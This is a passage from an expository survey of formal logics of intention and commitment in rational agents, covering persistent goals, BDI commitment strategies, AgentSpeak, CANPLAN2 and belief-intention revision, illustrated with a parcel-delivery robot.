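Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, argues that these rules make intentions too hard to drop. In his example, Joe intends to go to Mars, then realises that he doesn't want to suffer through the training. He hasn't been to Mars, and he doesn't believe that he could never get there. His reason for going was to be in the history books as a pioneer, and he still wants that. So the rules require him to keep his intention, although giving it up seems sensible.

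Singh objects to letting agents drop a goal when they believe it has become too burdensome, because the rule then amounts to keeping an intention for as long as it is worth keeping. Any rational agent does this, and it makes intentions redundant because the agent has to work out what is best at every moment anyway. The same problem arises if we make Joe's goal relative to a more convenient reason, such as "I want fame and can bear the training", because if any reason is allowed, so is "this is still worth my while".

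Singh prefers to measure commitment by the effort an agent is willing to make. The agent sets this level when it adopts the intention, based on how much it expects to gain. It reconsiders only after making much more effort than that, or after trying every safe, low-effort method it knows. If the robot allots a fifth of its battery to the parcel, one crowded corridor is no reason to reconsider, but a whole morning of them might be. This seems closer to what Bratman had in mind, since the agent avoids constant deliberation but can still change its mind.

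A second difficulty is that the persistence clause is about what will actually happen. Suppose two robots are in the same internal state on Monday, and on Wednesday a fault wipes the second robot's memory, so that it loses its goal without believing that the parcel has arrived or never will. By the definition, only the first robot had a persistent goal on Monday. It is odd to explain what a robot does on Tuesday by a state that depends on what happens to it on Wednesday. Creel also notes that agents can be wrong about their own commitments, because they need not be aware of the persistence clause.

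Singh avoids this in *Intentions*, a chapter of a later book, by treating persistence as a constraint on how agents revise their strategies and not as part of what "intend" means. Herzig and Lorini go further and derive persistence from an account of how choices change. After each event, the agent's chosen worlds are the ones it had before, moved forward by that event. They can then prove:

```
AGoal p  ∧  ¬Choice [a]⊥   →   [a] (Bel p ∨ AGoal p)
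```

In English, if an agent has an achievement goal and event *a* happens next in at least one of its chosen worlds, then after *a* the agent either believes it has reached the goal or still has the goal. If the robot has to wait for the lift in some of its chosen worlds, waiting won't change its goal. If the lift catches fire, which happens in none of its chosen worlds, the robot has to choose again.

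The proof assumes, among other simplifications, that the agent notices every event and learns only that it has happened. The result also depends on how detailed the chosen worlds are. If the corridor is empty in all of them, the robot will have to reconsider whenever it meets a cleaner.

### Meaning to do it

A persistent goal is not yet an intention, because the robot could have the persistent goal that it stop raining. Cohen and Levesque define an intention as a persistent goal to have *done* something in the right frame of mind. There are two definitions, one for intending an action and one for intending a state of affairs. In the second, READY(e) is shorthand for the frame of mind:

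```
(INTEND1 x a)  ≡  (P-GOAL x [DONE x (BEL x (HAPPENS a))?; a])

(INTEND2 x p)  ≡  (P-GOAL x ∃e (DONE x READY(e)?; e; p?))

READY(e) is true if and only if

(1)  (BEL x ∃e′ (HAPPENS x e′; p?))
(2)  ¬(GOAL x ¬(HAPPENS x e; p?))
```

To intend an action *a* is to have a persistent goal of having done *a* immediately after believing that one was about to do it.

To intend a state *p* is to have a persistent goal of having done some sequence of events *e* that ended with *p* true. Immediately before doing *e*, the agent must have believed that it was about to do something, not necessarily *e*, that would end with *p* true. It must also have done *e* in at least one of its chosen worlds.

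The belief condition excludes accidents. Suppose the robot intends to ring the bell at Room 12, and its arm brushes against the button as it turns round, ringing the bell. If the goal were simply to have rung the bell, the robot would have achieved that goal. But the robot didn't believe it was about to ring the bell, so on this definition it has not yet done what it intended.

For states of affairs, this belief isn't enough. Roderick Chisholm described a man who intends to kill his uncle and is so agitated as he drives to the uncle's house that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. As he drove, the man believed he was about to do something that would end with his uncle dead, which was to drive to the house and kill him there. But none of his chosen worlds contained the accident, so he didn't carry out his intention. Similarly, if the robot skids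 on a wet floor and tips the parcel down a chute that happens to lead to Room 12, it hasn't delivered the parcel as it intended.

The belief requirement also excludes some successes that were not accidents. Davidson's copier never believes that he is about to make ten copies, so under this definition he can't carry out an intention to make ten. Anscombe's claim that agents know what they are doing faced the same counterexample, and requiring only belief instead of knowledge does not avoid it.

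Herzig and Lorini point out that the definition doesn't require the action to *cause* the result. If I have breakfast just before sunrise, the definition counts me as intending the sunrise. Realism contributes to this, because anything I firmly expect is already in all my chosen worlds. The same problem arises with the robot after its skid. It hasn't yet carried out its intention to get the parcel to Room 12. It then rolls back to its charging dock, correctly believing that the parcel will be in Room 12 when the robot reaches the dock. This is enough to satisfy INTEND2, which doesn't require the parcel to have been anywhere else beforehand.

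They also report an objection from the computer scientist David Sadek that the definition is too strict, since an agent may intend to get something done by asking someone else. To deal with both problems, they replace the condition about the agent's own action with one that uses the "sees to it that" operator. An agent then intends *p* if it has *p* as an achievement goal and believes that nobody else, including nature, will see to it that *p* comes about.

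Under this definition, nobody intends the sunrise, but a student who expects to fail an exam and is sorry about it does intend to fail. He is sure that he will fail, so he fails in all of his chosen worlds, and he doesn't think that anybody else will cause the failure. The chosen worlds contain both what an agent wants and what it merely expects, and adding conditions about who causes an outcome won't separate the two.

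### Does persistence lead to success?

Cohen and Levesque prove a theorem about when a persistent goal comes true. In Creel's notation:

```
if     (P-GOAL x p)
and    □(COMPETENT x p)
and    ¬[BEFORE (BEL x □¬p) ¬(GOAL x (LATER p))]
then   ◇p
```

Competence means that *x* believes *p* only when *p* is true. The next condition means that *x* doesn't come to believe that *p* is hopeless before giving up the goal. A background assumption, *no infinite persistence*, is that nobody keeps a goal forever.

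The proof is short:

1. At some point *x* gives up the goal, because nobody keeps a goal for ever.
2. The goal was persistent, so by then *x* had come to believe either that *p* was true or that it never would be.
3. *x* did not believe that *p* would never be true, so *x* believed that *p* was true.
4. *x* is competent about *p*, so *p* was true.

Singh's counterexample, which Creel quotes, concerns Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor. Singh can have the persistent goal that Kohl is on top of Mount Everest. He can always be competent about this, by never believing that Kohl is there when Kohl isn't, and he can remain hopeful for ever. It follows that Kohl will reach the top of Everest, although neither man has done anything to bring this about. Likewise, a hopeful robot with a good camera could stay in its dock and be certain that the parcel would get to Room 12.

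The theorem may not be the source of the error. Creel calls the assumption of no infinite persistence the crux of the proof, and drops it. But by the definition of BEFORE, the condition about hopelessness already implies that *x* gives up the goal at some point, so the theorem is still valid without the assumption. The theorem is also harmless. It means only that if an agent gives up a persistent goal without losing hope, it must have thought it had succeeded, and a competent agent is right about that.

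Creel is right to drop the assumption, because it forces even an agent that never comes to believe its goal is impossible to give up that goal. By the definition of a persistent goal, such an agent can give up only if it believes it has succeeded, and competence makes this belief true. Without the assumption, the robot can stay in its dock for ever while the parcel stays where it is.

Singh's larger complaint is that the theorem leaves out ability. "Fanaticism is no cure for incompetence", he writes in *Combining Intentions and Know-How*, another chapter of his book. A man who intends to swim across a river won't get across if he walks away from the bank, or if the only way he knows to cross is by the bridge. Singh proves instead that an agent will achieve *p* if it meets three conditions:

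- It has a strategy that leads to *p* whenever anyone follows it successfully.
- It knows how to follow that strategy, whatever the outcome of each step.
- It acts on the strategy, by choosing one of the actions that the strategy calls for.

Singh also reverses Cohen and Levesque's order of explanation. They assume that agents eventually drop their goals and use this to prove that agents succeed. Singh proves that an agent with the necessary know-how succeeds, so if agents drop their intentions on success, this agent eventually drops its intention.

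But hardly anybody has know-how in this sense. Singh knows how to drive to work in the ordinary sense, but his car might break down or a bridge might collapse. He therefore restricts the theorem to models of normal conditions and leaves open how to decide what is normal. Müller's strategies for unfinished actions needed a similar restriction.

### Ringing twice

Creel takes two more counterexamples from Singh. In the first, the robot rings the bell at Room 12 on purpose, nobody comes, and it wants to ring again. An intention to ring is defined as a persistent goal of having just rung, having believed beforehand that one was about to. A persistent goal has to be for something the agent believes to be false, but the robot believes it has just done this. So it can't intend to ring again, at least until it has done something else.

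Creel replies that agents intend actions for their results, not for their own sake. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) give the example of a lumberjack who strikes the same tree many times. He intends a different cut each time, because each blow has to go deeper than the last. Somebody who rings an alarm a second time means to warn the people who are within earshot then.

This works whenever we can find a new result for each repetition. It is less convincing for someone who drums their fingers for no particular reason. Creel accepts that an agent that merely reacts to its surroundings might intend the same result over and over, but answers that such agents have no use for a logic of intention. That answer doesn't cover people who drum their fingers, because they can plan.

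### Two orders at once

In Singh's other example, a man who runs a cafeteria has one order for coffee and one for tea. For each order he intends a sequence of three steps: pick up a cup, fill it, and take it to the table. He picks up a cup before deciding whether to fill it with coffee or tea, which may depend on which pot is ready. So when he starts, he doesn't believe of either sequence that he is about to do all of it. Whichever drink he serves, he hasn't carried out his intention, because INTEND1 requires him to have believed beforehand that he would do the entire sequence.

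Creel points out that he can still *have* both intentions, since he might expect to go through each sequence in the right frame of mind later. But this doesn't resolve the case of the coffee he has just served.

Creel's amendment defines a weak and a strong kind of intention. The symbol *s* stands for an expected outcome, which the logic represents as a set of possible worlds, and "s¿" tests whether that outcome has occurred.

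```
Intending an action, weakly and strongly:

(WEAK-INTEND1 x a)  ≡  ∃s (P-GOAL x (DONE x a; s¿))
(INTEND′1 x a)      ≡  ∃s [ (BEL x (HAPPENS x a; s¿)) ∧
                            (P-GOAL x (DONE x a; s¿)) ]

Intending a state of affairs, weakly and strongly:

(WEAK-INTEND2 x p)  ≡  (P-GOAL x ∃a (DONE x a; p?))
(INTEND′2 x p)      ≡  ∃e [ (BEL x (HAPPENS x e; p?)) ∧
                            (WEAK-INTEND2 x p) ]
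```

An agent weakly intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done it with a certain outcome. It weakly intends a state if it has a persistent goal of having done something that ended in that state. To have a strong intention, the agent must also believe that it is about to do a particular thing that will succeed. This belief is the "expectation" in the title. Creel and colleagues compare weak intentions to intentions for the future, and strong intentions to the intention in action.

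The man in the cafeteria weakly intends to serve coffee and weakly intends to serve tea. Once he has chosen a pot, he probably strongly intends to serve that drink.

The agent's belief about what it is about to do, previously part of the goal, is now a separate condition that applies only while the agent is acting. As a result, agents can fulfil weak intentions by accident. Creel accepts that Chisholm's driver has fulfilled his weak intention to kill his uncle, although the driver had no strong intention to do what he did. This is arguably an improvement, because whether a commitment is over and whether the agent acted intentionally are separate questions, which the original definition combined. When the parcel slides down the chute to Room 12, for example, the robot should stop trying to deliver it, even though it didn't deliver it on purpose.

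Creel adds an assumption of *no infinite deferral*, which stops agents from putting things off for ever. It implies that if an agent weakly intends *p*, and doesn't lose hope before giving up the goal, then at some point it strongly intends *p*. The published paper applies the assumption to every persistent goal, not just to weak intentions. This seems to be a mistake, because anyone who confidently expects the sun to rise has a persistent goal that it will, and would then have to form a strong intention to make it rise.

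Creel also replaces Singh's theorem about success. In Creel's version, if an agent strongly intends *p* and correctly believes that it is about to bring *p* about, then *p* will come true. This is hard to dispute, but it explains much less than Singh's theorem, which describes when such a belief would be correct.

### Is a persistent goal a plan?

Cohen and Levesque claim that their theory accounts for three roles that Bratman gives to intentions. An intention gives the agent problems to solve and rules out conflicting intentions, and the agent tracks whether its attempts succeed.

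The theory accounts fairly well for how an agent tracks whether its attempts succeed. If the robot tries to deliver the parcel and sees that it has failed, it keeps its persistent goal unless it now believes the delivery is impossible. The theory also rules out some conflicting intentions. If the robot intends to deliver the parcel, and always believes that locking the storeroom would make this permanently impossible, it can't intend to lock the storeroom and then deliver the parcel.

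Setting problems is harder to capture. If the robot intends to get the parcel to Room 12 and believes that it must call the lift to do so, means-end coherence requires it to intend to call the lift. But an agent can have a persistent goal without having one for everything it believes the goal will involve. Cohen and Levesque want this result because it lets agents avoid intending side effects. Suppose the robot also believes that delivering the parcel will scuff the floor. "The parcel arrives only if the robot calls the lift" and "the parcel arrives only if the robot scuffs the floor" have the same logical form, so if the definition doesn't require the robot to intend to scuff the floor, it doesn't require the robot to intend to call the lift either. The two differ because calling the lift is a step in the robot's plan, but the definition doesn't mention steps.

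Goals relative to a reason can supply some of the missing structure. The robot might have a persistent goal to call the lift, relative to its goal of delivering the parcel, and a persistent goal to press the button, relative to calling the lift. If it gives up the delivery, it may give up the other two goals as well. This resembles the nested answers to Anscombe's question "Why?", and it fits the example of Rosie, who intends to replace the picture tube only as a way of fixing the display. But the definitions don't require the robot to adopt these further goals, or to adopt them in time.

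Persistent goals also don't combine as the parts of a plan do. According to Creel, having one persistent goal for *p* and another for *q* doesn't imply having one for "*p* and *q*". Herzig and Lorini explain that this is right because somebody who intends to be in Bordeaux and intends to be in Frankfurt doesn't intend to be in both at once. But two separate goals don't settle which city comes first, as a plan normally would.

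Creel tested the amended theory by writing a small agent program. To find sequences of actions, the program needed rules about what each action achieves. Creel calls a sequence that the agent knows but hasn't adopted a *recipe*, much as Bratman, Israel and Pollack kept their plan library separate from the plans that Rosie has adopted. The logic can represent an agent that intends a complete sequence of actions, and one that intends to reach a goal by some unspecified sequence. Clara is somewhere between the two, because she has settled on the mountains but not yet on a train.

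## How do artificial agents keep and drop intentions?

By Cohen and Levesque's definition, the parcel robot can't have an intention on Monday if a fault is going to wipe its memory on Wednesday. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) avoids this result by treating intention as a basic attitude, alongside belief and goal, instead of defining it. Commitment becomes a rule about how intentions change rather than part of what "intend" means. On Monday, the robot therefore does intend to deliver the parcel, whether or not it is also committed to doing so.

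### Worlds that are trees

In Cohen and Levesque's theory, a possible world is a single line of events. In Rao and Georgeff's, each world is itself a tree with one past and many futures. This separates what the robot doesn't know from what it can still choose. If it doesn't know whether the lift works, it considers two trees possible, one with a working lift and one without. The branches within each tree are what might still happen there, including the robot's own options.

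The logic assigns the agent a set of belief worlds, a set of goal worlds and a set of intention worlds at each moment:

```
BEL(p)         p is true now in every belief world
GOAL(p)        p is true now in every goal world
INTEND(p)      p is true now in every intention world

optional(f)    f is true on at least one future from here
inevitable(f)  f is true on every future from here
```

The three sets are linked. Every belief world must contain a goal world, which we get by cutting off branches, and every goal world must contain an intention world in the same way. For the robot, one such series might be:

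```
Belief world      now --+-- take the lift --- parcel in Room 12
                        +-- take the ramp --- parcel in Room 12
                        +-- stay put -------- parcel at the dock

Goal world        now --+-- take the lift --- parcel in Room 12
                        +-- take the ramp --- parcel in Room 12

Intention world   now ----- take the lift --- parcel in Room 12
```

In the intention world, the parcel inevitably reaches Room 12. In the belief world this is only optional, because the robot might stay put. So the robot can intend the delivery without believing it will happen.

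Modelling the future as a tree of possible branches helps with an old puzzle about a rescuer and a girl in mortal danger, Little Nell. The rescuer intends to save her and is confident of succeeding, so he believes that she will be safe. But then there seems to be nothing left for him to do, and he drops his intention. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) explain in *BDI Logics* that the puzzle arises easily if there is only one future. With a tree, the rescuer believes only that Nell is safe on some branches. She dies on others, so he has no reason to drop his intention.

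The trees also distinguish trying from succeeding, since each step along a branch is either a successful or a failed attempt at some action. Failing also differs from doing nothing. For example, a thief who bungles a bank robbery has changed his situation in ways that a thief who stayed at home has not. One axiom requires an agent that intends to perform a basic action at the very next moment to attempt it. Meyer and colleagues find this too strict because an agent might prefer to wait, but an agent that prefers to wait doesn't intend to act at the very next moment.

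Because the logic treats intention as basic, it restricts which trees can be intention worlds without explaining what makes a tree one of them. It also shares a defect with most logics of this type, in that the agent intends every logical truth.

### Three kinds of commitment

Rao and Georgeff define three kinds of committed agent. In the formulas, "f U g" means that *f* stays true until *g* becomes true, or forever if *g* never does. For the robot, *p* is "the parcel is in Room 12". I(p) is short for INTEND(inevitable ◇p), the intention that the parcel will get there whatever happens.

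```
Blind:          I(p) → inevitable( I(p) U BEL(p) )

Single-minded:  I(p) → inevitable( I(p) U ( BEL(p) ∨

¬BEL(optional ◇p) ) )

Open-minded:    I(p) → inevitable( I(p) U ( BEL(p) ∨

¬GOAL(optional ◇p) ) )
```

A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent may also drop its intention when it no longer believes that success is possible, and an open-minded agent may drop its intention when success is no longer one of its goals.

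| What happens | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot sees the parcel in Room 12 | May drop | May drop | May drop |
| The lift breaks, but there is a ramp | Must keep | Must keep | Must keep while delivery is a goal |
| The lift breaks, and the robot knows no other way exists | Must keep | Drops | Drops |
| The sender withdraws the request | Must keep | Must keep | Drops if delivery stops being a goal |

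The open-minded robot gives up in the third row because no agent in this logic can have a goal that it believes is impossible. The same rule constrains the blind robot. It has to keep its intention, and the links between the three sets imply that it can intend the delivery only while it believes the delivery is possible. So it can never accept that the broken lift was the only way up.

In the last row, the single-minded robot must also keep delivery as a *goal*, since it can't intend what isn't a goal. Only the open-minded robot can respond to the withdrawal. The logic doesn't make even that robot's goal depend on the sender's wishes, so a designer would have to add that connection.

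The single-minded robot is also quicker to give up than Cohen and Levesque's. Suppose the lift breaks and the robot doesn't know whether anybody can repair it. In some of its belief worlds the parcel can still arrive, and in others it can't. The robot therefore believes neither that delivery is possible nor that it is impossible, and it drops the intention because it no longer believes delivery is possible. A robot with a persistent goal would carry on until it believed delivery was impossible. That seems closer to what people do, since they often try to open a jar without knowing whether they can.

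Agents can also be committed to means as well as ends, and the two kinds of commitment can differ. Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. Such a robot could decide that the parcel no longer matters. But while it is delivering the parcel and has settled on the lift, it won't consider the ramp unless it stops believing that it can use the lift.

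Like Cohen and Levesque, they prove that committed agents succeed under certain conditions, and they assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. They admit that their first results hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, so they add a theorem about a single-minded agent that does only what it intends and doesn't lose its beliefs along the way. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the intended actions may have nothing to do with the goal. A robot that intentionally drove in circles around its dock would meet these conditions, and the theorem would still imply that it will come to believe that the parcel has arrived, because the robot is assumed to drop its intention eventually.

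### An interpreter for plans

The commitment formulas refer to every possible future, which a program can't inspect. A program needs stored data and rules for changing them. Meyer and colleagues describe a logic called KARO that is closer to what a program needs. Each agent has an agenda of actions and special actions for adding and removing items. An agent can't remove an action while it knows that it can perform that action and that the result is still one of its goals. Meyer and colleagues consider this approach more computable because it makes commitments persist without mentioning an endless future.

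Programmers already had working systems. The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) dates from 1987, and a system of this type diagnosed faults on the space shuttle. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, saw little or no connection between theory and practice and set out to provide one. Rao later condensed the PRS approach into a small programming language, AgentSpeak. *Engineering AgentSpeak(L)*, which builds a more detailed model of that language, still found a gap between formal models and working systems.

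These programs use plans that a programmer has written in advance. Each plan has a trigger, a condition for using it, and a list of steps. The parcel robot might have three:

```
deliver the parcel : the robot is holding the parcel
      ← get upstairs; go to Room 12; put the parcel down

get upstairs : the lift seems to be working
      ← call the lift; ride up

get upstairs : the ramp is open
      ← drive up the ramp
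```

The interpreter repeats a simple cycle:

1. It picks an event, such as a new request, a change in the robot's beliefs, or a subgoal that a running plan has reached.
2. It finds the plans whose trigger matches the event, and keeps those whose condition the robot believes to be true. These are the *applicable* plans.
3. It selects one of them. If the event came from outside, the plan starts a new intention. If it was a subgoal, the plan goes on top of the intention that produced it.
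4. It chooses one of the current intentions and carries out the next step of its top plan.
5. When the top plan is finished, it removes that plan and returns to the one below.

An intention is therefore a stack of partly completed plans. After the robot accepts the request and sets off for the lift, the stack is:

```
top      call the lift; ride up                serves "get upstairs"
bottom   go to Room 12; put the parcel down    serves "deliver the parcel"
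```

Each plan serves the one below it. The robot also makes each choice as late as it can. It doesn't decide how to get upstairs until it reaches that step, so earlier changes in the building won't disrupt a detailed route it has already planned. But it may commit to a delivery before finding out that every way upstairs is closed.

### When the lift is out of order

Now suppose the lift seemed to be working, but the robot arrives and finds it out of order. The ramp is open. A robot that is single-minded about the delivery has to keep its intention, because it still believes the parcel can reach Room 12.

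AgentSpeak doesn't guarantee this. In their 2007 paper *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, Sebastian Sardina and Lin Padgham point out that it allows an agent to drop a whole intention as soon as it can't take the next step. They call this a low level of commitment, since the obstacle may be temporary or avoidable. The robot could lose the bottom plan along with the top one, and abandon the parcel because of a problem with the lift. Systems in use typically try another applicable plan when one fails, so in this respect AgentSpeak was a poor model of the programs it was meant to distil.

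A deeper difference is that all three of the logic's commitment formulas mention *p*, the state the agent is trying to reach, while the AgentSpeak interpreter has no record of which state would count as success. In AgentSpeak, "deliver the parcel" only triggers a plan. If the robot completes every step but has gone to Room 21 by mistake, the intention is over, even if the robot then reads the number on the door. If a colleague takes the parcel to Room 12 while the robot is waiting for the lift, nothing in the interpreter makes the robot stop. The programmer must write any tests for these cases into the plans.

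### Goals with a success condition

Later languages therefore added *declarative goals*, which describe a state to reach and not just a procedure to run. In CAN, a language from 2002, a declarative goal has three parts:

```
Goal( success condition,  procedure,  failure condition )

Goal( the parcel is in Room 12,
      deliver the parcel,
      the sender has withdrawn the request )
```

The agent uses the procedure to bring about the success condition. If the procedure ends without doing so, the agent tries again. It gives up if the failure condition becomes true. CANPLAN, a successor to CAN, lets the agent work out a sequence of steps and check that it leads to success before acting.

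These languages make the opposite mistake to AgentSpeak. In Sardina and Padgham's example, a thirsty agent goes to a shop to buy a can of soda and finds it sold out. The shop has plenty of water, so the agent should buy that instead. An AgentSpeak agent may give up on quenching its thirst, while a CAN or CANPLAN agent may wait indefinitely for a soda delivery, because buying soda is a declarative goal that it has neither achieved nor seen fail.

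Their own language, CANPLAN2, allows this through two changes. The agent abandons a blocked plan only if it has another one it can act on, and otherwise waits. It restarts a goal only if restarting offers something new to try. Otherwise the goal itself counts as blocked, and the agent can look for another way to achieve the higher-level goal it serves. The agent looks for alternatives as low in the goal hierarchy as possible, so if a second shop across the road sold soda, and the agent had a plan for going there, it would try that before switching to water. At the end of each cycle, it also checks whether any of its goals have succeeded or failed.

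Sardina and Padgham prove that an agent in this language drops a declarative goal only in two kinds of case. Either the agent believes that the goal's success or failure condition is now true, or the goal served a higher goal that has ended, that the agent can now pursue in another way, or for which its planner has found no solution. They call this "flexible single-minded" commitment.

The term "single-minded" doesn't quite fit CANPLAN2. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, a single-minded agent gives up when it no longer believes that success is possible. In CANPLAN2, it gives up when it believes that a failure condition written by the programmer holds, and that condition need not have anything to do with possibility. The paper's example is a robot with the goal of getting a room clean, whose failure condition is that it has other work to do. Other work doesn't make cleaning impossible, but it is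 a reason for no longer wanting to clean, as in Cohen and Levesque's account of goals held relative to a reason. Allowing such conditions makes the language more useful, but it leaves the programmer to decide how committed the robot is. For example, a delivery robot will keep trying to deliver a parcel after the request is withdrawn unless the programmer has included withdrawal as a failure condition.

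A robot can still be too persistent. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge that an agent may always have a plan it can execute and yet never achieve its goal. If the lift button lights up whenever the robot presses it but the lift never comes, the robot might go on pressing.

### Which goals become intentions?

CANPLAN2 also lets an agent adopt a goal without checking whether it conflicts with the goals it already has. Khan (2018), in *Rational Agents*, deals with such conflicts by ranking goals. He works in McCarthy and Hayes's situation calculus, and adds infinite paths to represent complete futures. An agent's intentions are the "prioritized intersection" of its goals. Roughly, we go down the list from the most important goal, keeping each one that is compatible with what the agent knows and with the goals already kept. The resulting intentions are therefore always consistent with one another.

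Suppose the robot's most important goal is to deliver the parcel by noon, and a less important one is to sweep the lobby, which will take all morning. The lift is broken, so the robot can't deliver the parcel in time and intends to sweep instead. At nine o'clock somebody unexpectedly repairs the lift. Khan describes two kinds of agent. An *optimizing* robot would stop sweeping and take up the delivery, while a *committed* robot would keep sweeping, because it sticks to its intentions even when it could pursue a more important goal that conflicts with them.

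The word "intention" adds little to a description of the optimizing robot. Anyone who knew its ranked goals and its knowledge at nine o'clock could work out what it intends without knowing its earlier decisions. The committed robot is closer to Bratman's idea of an agent with plans. Two committed robots could face the same lift, lobby and list of requests, and one could be sweeping while the other delivered the parcel, because only the first had already taken on the sweeping when the lift was repaired. In this example, though, the optimizing robot clearly does better, so this kind of commitment needs further justification.

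Khan builds a programming language, SR-APL, on the committed version. SR-APL keeps an agent's goals and adopted plans consistent with each other and with what the agent knows. He describes this as a model of an idealised agent. A robot that had to check every new plan against everything it knew might have little time left to deliver parcels.

### Is a stored plan an intention?

Calling one of the parcel robot's data structures an intention does not show that the robot intends to deliver the parcel. A washing machine also stores a sequence of steps that controls what it does, and nobody thinks it intends to rinse the clothes.

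An AgentSpeak stack does more than this. The robot selects its plans based on its beliefs, and when it reaches a subgoal, it looks for a means of achieving it. Its plans persist by default, because the interpreter doesn't reconsider the choice of the lift at every step. Bratman said that intentions do these three things, but he also said that they rule out conflicting options, which the stack doesn't do. The robot could accept one request to be in Room 12 at noon and another to be at the dock at noon, and discover the conflict only when it was due in both places. Rosie, the repair robot in the 1988 design, had a filter to rule out such conflicts.

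It is also unclear what an AgentSpeak robot is trying to achieve. If a programmer replaced "deliver the parcel" with "job 17" throughout the program, the robot would behave the same way. A success condition such as "the parcel is in Room 12" is different, because the robot compares it with beliefs it gets from its sensors. The robot stops when it learns that a colleague has already delivered the parcel, just as the would-be poisoner loses his reason to pump when he learns of the filter. There is therefore a stronger case that a robot with declarative goals is acting in order to get the parcel to Room 12, and not merely performing the movements.

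Even so, the robot has something more like an intention in action than an intention for the future. The would-be poisoner's decision on Monday led him to turn down other work for Friday. In AgentSpeak and CANPLAN2, the steps lower in the stack don't affect what else the robot agrees to do. They can in SR-APL, where a committed robot that had agreed to be in Room 12 at noon wouldn't also take on a goal that required it to be at the dock then.

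## How should plans change when beliefs change?

A robot can detect that two appointments clash only if it records when it intends to do things. In *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective*, Shoham (2009) proposed giving the agent one database for beliefs and another for intentions, with a planning program that adds entries to both. Each intention is a pair (*a*, *t*), meaning that the agent intends to do action *a* at time *t*. Beliefs also have times, so "there is bread at time 2" and "there is bread at time 3" are separate entries.

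Shoham's account of intention is far simpler than Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals. According to van Zee, Dastani and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency Conditions for Beliefs and Intentions*, Shoham thought that a theory of intention could serve psychology, the study of social life or the design of artefacts, and that we should judge it by the purpose it serves. His own purpose was to design artefacts. He regarded intentions to do one thing at one time as the building blocks of more complex ones, and thought that even the simple ones were complicated enough to manage.

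Van Zee, Doder and colleagues report in *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) that a textbook Shoham co-wrote calls Cohen and Levesque's approach "the road to hell". They add that the logic is so complicated that nobody investigated its basic mathematical properties, such as whether a program can always decide if a formula could be true. Shoham's article treats intentions as database entries, which allowed him to build on AGM, an existing theory of belief revision named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. He later helped develop Timeful, a calendar application that Google bought in 2015, and he says the article contributed directly to its success.

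Van Zee and colleagues illustrate the practical problem with an imaginary household robot called Bobby. The first version abandons each task when somebody gives it another. The second leaves every task until the last moment, and reaches the shop minutes after closing time because an open drawbridge delayed it. The third can't rearrange its timetable. When someone tells it at noon to clean the house, which takes three hours, it misses its two o'clock shopping trip and there is no dinner.

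### Expecting bread

Suppose a kitchen robot intends to bake bread at noon. It believes it will have bread afterwards, so it can plan to serve sandwiches. But this belief depends on the intention. If the robot decides not to bake but keeps the belief, it will still plan to serve sandwiches it can't make.

The belief that there will be bread can also cause trouble while the robot still intends to bake. If the robot checks its database to see whether it needs to bake, and finds that there will be bread, it may conclude that it doesn't need to. The Little Nell puzzle began with Drew McDermott's description of a program with this kind of fault, which keeps deleting its plan to rescue her and then making it again.

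Van Zee and colleagues avoid both problems by separating two kinds of belief. *Strong beliefs* are about what is possible or inevitable, however the agent decides to act. *Weak beliefs* are whatever follows from the strong beliefs if the agent carries out its intentions. The robot strongly believes that baking would produce bread, and weakly believes that there will be bread. The database stores only the strong beliefs, so when the agent drops an intention, the weak beliefs that depended on it disappear too.

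### What an intention takes for granted

An agent should expect its intended actions to have their normal results. But it need not already believe that it will be able to perform them, since agents often plan actions before making the arrangements that make those actions possible. Someone may intend to take the train to Paris tomorrow without knowing whether any tickets are left, but she can't rationally intend this if she believes that the tickets have sold out.

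Shoham therefore proposed that an agent that intends an action must not believe that the action's preconditions will fail. The agent may assume they will hold until it learns otherwise. This requirement is weaker than Bratman's means-end coherence, because the agent doesn't have to do anything about the tickets.

To make this precise, van Zee and colleagues use a tree of possible futures in which every step takes one unit of time and has an action attached. The agent does exactly one action at each step, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. A path is one complete route through the tree. The main expressions are:

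```
do(a)ₜ         the agent does a at time t
post(a)ₜ       the result of a holds at time t
pre(a, b)ₜ     the conditions are met for doing a at time t
               and b straight afterwards
□ₜ f           f is true on every path that matches this one
               up to time t
◇ₜ f           f is true on at least one such path
```

Four rules connect actions with their conditions and results:

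```
do(a)ₜ → post(a)ₜ₊₁
pre(a)ₜ → ◇ₜ do(a)ₜ
pre(a, b)ₜ ∧ do(a)ₜ → pre(b)ₜ₊₁
pre(a, b)ₜ → pre(a)ₜ
```

Under the axioms, doing an action produces its result, and an agent can do any action whose conditions are met. If the conditions for doing *a* and then *b* are met, then the conditions for *a* are met now, and those for *b* will be met once the agent has done *a*. Similar rules cover longer sequences. The paper proves that its full list of axioms captures the logic exactly, and that a program can always decide whether a formula could be true.

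Strong beliefs are built from statements beginning with □₀ or ◇₀, which describe the whole tree. Let SB be the agent's strong beliefs and *I* its intentions, and let Cn stand for everything that follows from a set of statements. Then:

```
Weak beliefs:   WB(SB, I) = Cn( SB ∪ { do(a)ₜ : (a, t) ∈ I } )

Coherence:      SB does not imply ¬Cohere(I)
```

Cohere(*I*) is the statement that some path meets the conditions for doing all the intended actions in order. If the robot intends to buy flour at time 1 and bake at time 2, Cohere(*I*) is ◇₀ pre(buy, bake)₁. Any action may fill a gap between two intended actions. The agent doesn't have to believe Cohere(*I*), so its intentions can be coherent simply because it knows very little.

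### Rules for revising both databases

Suppose the agent learns a new fact *φ* and adopts a new intention *i*. It first revises its strong beliefs, which a single formula *ψ* can express, without considering its intentions. This order prevents wishful thinking, because wanting a plan to work can't affect what the agent believes is possible.

Van Zee and colleagues use six standard postulates from the AGM tradition for revising beliefs. The agent must accept the new fact, and if the fact is compatible with its old beliefs, the agent adds it without giving any of them up. If the new fact is consistent, the resulting beliefs must be too, and rewording the fact must not change the result. Under the last two postulates, learning two facts together has the same result as learning the first and then adding the second, provided that the second is compatible with the agent's beliefs after learning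 the first.

The agent then revises its intentions. The new set, *I*′, must satisfy five more postulates:

```
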